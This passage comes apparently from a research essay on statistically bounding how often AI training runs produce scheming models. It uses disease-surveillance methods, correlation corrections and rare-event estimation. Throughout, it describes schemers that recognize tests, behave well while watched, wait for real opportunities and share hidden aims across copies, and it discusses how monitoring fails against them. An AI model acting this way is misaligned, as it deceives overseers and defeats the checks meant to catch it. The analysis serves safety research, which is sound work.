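If the test catches only half of all schemers, the limit from ten clean runs rises from 26% to 52%. If it catches only a quarter, the formula gives more than 100%, so the ten runs do not rule out any rate. The same is true of 512 clean runs if the test catches only one schemer in 200.

Here *d* is the chance that the researchers' tests, taken together, expose a scheming model. Asking more questions increases *d* if the schemer occasionally gives itself away at random. It helps much less if the schemer recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them. In that case *d* may be close to zero, and training more models would not solve the problem.

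Nobody knows *d* for scheming. Researchers could deliberately train models to scheme and count how many a test catches, but schemers that arose naturally might be better at hiding. A wrong guess about *d* could also go unnoticed. As Meletis and colleagues point out, a surveillance program can miss an outbreak, and a single miss is compatible with any imperfect test.

False positives cause the opposite problem. Veterinarians usually investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, so they can treat the whole procedure as free of false positives. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a suspicious model is a schemer.

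### Runs that share a base model

The limits also assume that the runs are independent, and fine-tuning runs from the same base model are not. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. In *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, Stevenson (2021) gives the example of an aid project that wants to know how many households still use the cookstoves it gave them. Neighbors tend to be alike, so visiting 75 households in one village provides much less information than visiting 75 households chosen from the whole province. The correction is

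equivalent number of independent cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, or the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the cookstove example ρ is 0.2, so the 75 households are worth about 4.7 independent ones.

Now suppose a developer fine-tunes each of three base models ten times, and whether a model schemes has a correlation of 0.9 within a base model. The 30 models are worth 30/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 3.3 independent runs. If all 30 are clean, the upper limit is about 60%, whereas 30 independent runs would give 9.5%. More fine-tuning would hardly help. Even a million fine-tuned copies of each base model would be worth only 3.33 independent runs, but every new base model adds about 1.1. (The correction is exact for the precision of an estimated average and only approximate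 for a limit based on zero cases.)

The value of 0.9 is an assumption, and Stevenson notes that values above 0.4 are uncommon for animal diseases. But fine-tuned models can resemble each other far more than cows in a herd do. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, the base model accounted for 32% of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for 19%, which gives a ρ of about 0.63 among models with the same data recipe. With that value, the 30 models would be equivalent to about 4.5 independent runs. Nobody has measured the correlation for scheming, so it could be higher or lower.

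Chang and colleagues also show how much additional base models improve the precision of an estimate of a data recipe's average failure rate. The standard error was 3.44 percentage points with one model and 1.99 with three base models, each fine-tuned once. If their division of the variance applies here too, fine-tuning a single base model three times would have reduced the standard error only to about 3.0.

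### What a few clean runs can refute

Clean runs are much more informative about claims that scheming is common. If half of all runs produced a schemer that the test could recognize, five independent clean runs would happen only 3% of the time. The table gives the chance of an entirely clean result for other rates, again assuming a perfect test:

| Share of runs that produce a schemer | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
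|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 5.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

The strict counting argument belongs near the top of this table. If schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, as in Carlsmith's invented example, and training were equally likely to reach any goal, a single clean run would refute the argument. It would also refute Hubinger's low-path-dependence scenario, in which every seed produces a deceptive model. Repeating the run would mainly guard against mistakes.

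Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is harder to interpret because it expresses uncertainty and need not be the share of runs that produce schemers. One person might give a 25% chance that nine runs in ten produce schemers and a 75% chance that none do. After two clean runs, meaning runs that don't produce schemers, they should lower the 25% to about 0.3%. Someone else might be confident that each run independently has a 25% chance of producing a schemer. They would expect two clean runs 56% of the time, so seeing them should hardly change their estimate. A few seeds should therefore change someone's mind faster if they think runs would mostly agree.

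These refutations fail if the test misses most schemers. If 90% of runs produced schemers but the test caught only one schemer in ten, five runs would all pass the test 62% of the time.

The runs must also come from the right population. According to the work that Meletis and colleagues review, anyone who wants to show that a disease is absent should first specify what counts as a case, which animals and what period the claim covers, and what infection rate they want to exclude. A thousand BERT runs with no sign of scheming would not count against Carlsmith's estimate, because BERT is not capable of scheming.

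### Searching for a rare solution

Researchers who cannot do thousands of runs can look for rare solutions on purpose. Changing the loss, as Huang and colleagues did to get their poisoned networks, can produce a solution that ordinary training might not reach in any feasible number of runs. A successful search shows that the solution exists. To work out how often ordinary training would find it, researchers would need to know how much their changes had raised its probability, and no one knows how to calculate this for a large network.

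Another approach is to estimate how much of weight space a solution takes up. Scherlis and Belrose did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model, by estimating the chance that randomly drawn initial weights would give nearly the same outputs as the trained model without any training. They got about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, which they compare to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

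Training does not pick weights at random, so a number this small is not the probability that training produces such a model. At most, the relative volumes of two kinds of solution might indicate how often training reaches each, but volumes are hard to measure accurately. The basic method, like the one Huang and colleagues used, measures how far the region of similar networks extends from the trained weights in random directions. That region is long and thin, like a needle, and random directions nearly always miss its length, so the basic estimate is too small, usually by millions of orders of magnitude.

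Scherlis and Belrose improved the method for estimating volume by favoring directions in which the outputs change slowly, using information that the training program had already collected. The method rarely overestimates, so a larger estimate is usually more accurate, but nobody knows how far it still falls below the true volume. If the estimates for a schemer and a sincere model were both too low by unknown amounts, their ratio could be badly wrong. Researchers would also need a schemer to start from, and they could not learn from its volume how many other regions contained schemers.

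Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of *starting* weights from which training leads to a given behavior. This would correspond almost exactly to the probability they want, but they leave it for future work.

Volume may be more useful for detection. Scherlis and Belrose compared a poisoned image classifier with an ordinary one and could identify the poisoned one by its unusually small volume, using only training images on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. A similar measurement might expose schemers without having to elicit misbehavior, if they also take up unusually little volume. That is doubtful if deception is as simple as Hubinger thinks.

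### Rare outputs of one model

Researchers have made more progress in estimating the probability of rare *outputs*. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and defines a rare event as an unusual value of some property of a model's output. The model stays the same, so the randomness comes from the choice of words, not from training.

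Plain sampling is slow here too. An event with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ attempts, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, where plain sampling is not feasible.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and correct for the difference in how likely the two versions are to give each answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. The answer appears about 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version. Each appearance counts as 1/1,000, because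 the original is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer, so the estimate for the original is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 0.01%. Sampling the original directly would take about 10,000 attempts to see the answer once.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically check partly written answers and use more of their samples to continue those that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

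Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures before they happen. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny, and look at how the highest probability grows as they add prompts. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10<sup>8</sup> attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 does so once in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective of 10,000 should produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in ten.

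They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, including smaller samples, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Each forecast relies on the ten most effective prompts, so it can change a lot with the choice of test set. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use, which would be false for a schemer waiting for a real opportunity.

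Neither shortcut is easy to apply to rare models. Importance sampling works because a language model assigns a probability to every word, which lets researchers calculate how likely both versions were to write a given answer. They have no comparable way to calculate how likely a training process was to end in a given set of weights. Forecasting requires many cases and a measure of how close each one came to the rare event. Even if someone invented a scale for how close a model is to scheming, they would still need hundreds of runs, and the rare cases might not lie on a smooth trend. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 with its particular combination of preference and skill. If its true rate is 1 in 512, a study with 100 seeds would have had an 82% chance of missing it.

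They ask whether the most advanced AI models could include similar outliers and whether developers should look for signs of them early in training. They think repeating their experiment on such models is infeasible.

Testing one model thoroughly cannot replace training several. Suppose harmful actions occur once in 1,000 opportunities, averaged over all the models a training process could produce. If every model has a 0.1% chance of acting harmfully at each opportunity, 10,000 tests of any one model will almost certainly reveal the problem. But if one model in 1,000 always acts harmfully and the rest never do, 10,000 tests of one model have a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, the same as a single test. A schemer could also misbehave very rarely because it is waiting for a good opportunity. A low rate of harmful outputs is therefore weak evidence that schemers are rare.

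### One model in many copies

Rarity protects against failure differently in the two cases. When bad outputs are rare, more use makes a failure more likely. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disastrous answer, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Deploying a model more widely does not change whether it is a schemer. Suppose 1% of training runs produce schemers, and a developer deploys a million copies of the model from one run. The copies all have the same weights, so there is a 99% chance that none of them is a schemer and a 1% chance that all of them are. If they are all schemers, they share the same hidden aim, so comparing them with one another would not expose it, and the developer could not count on some copies to report the others.

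More training runs increase the risk that at least one deployed model is a schemer. If developers deployed models from 100 independent runs, each with a 1% chance of producing a schemer, that risk would be about 63%.

How low the upper limit needs to be depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Meletis and colleagues describe deciding how much to test by multiplying the probability of missing an infection by the damage it would do, then weighing this expected loss against the cost of more surveillance. Similarly, a 1% chance of a schemer might be acceptable in an experimental model that runs on one isolated computer, but not in a model that controls important systems in a million places at once.
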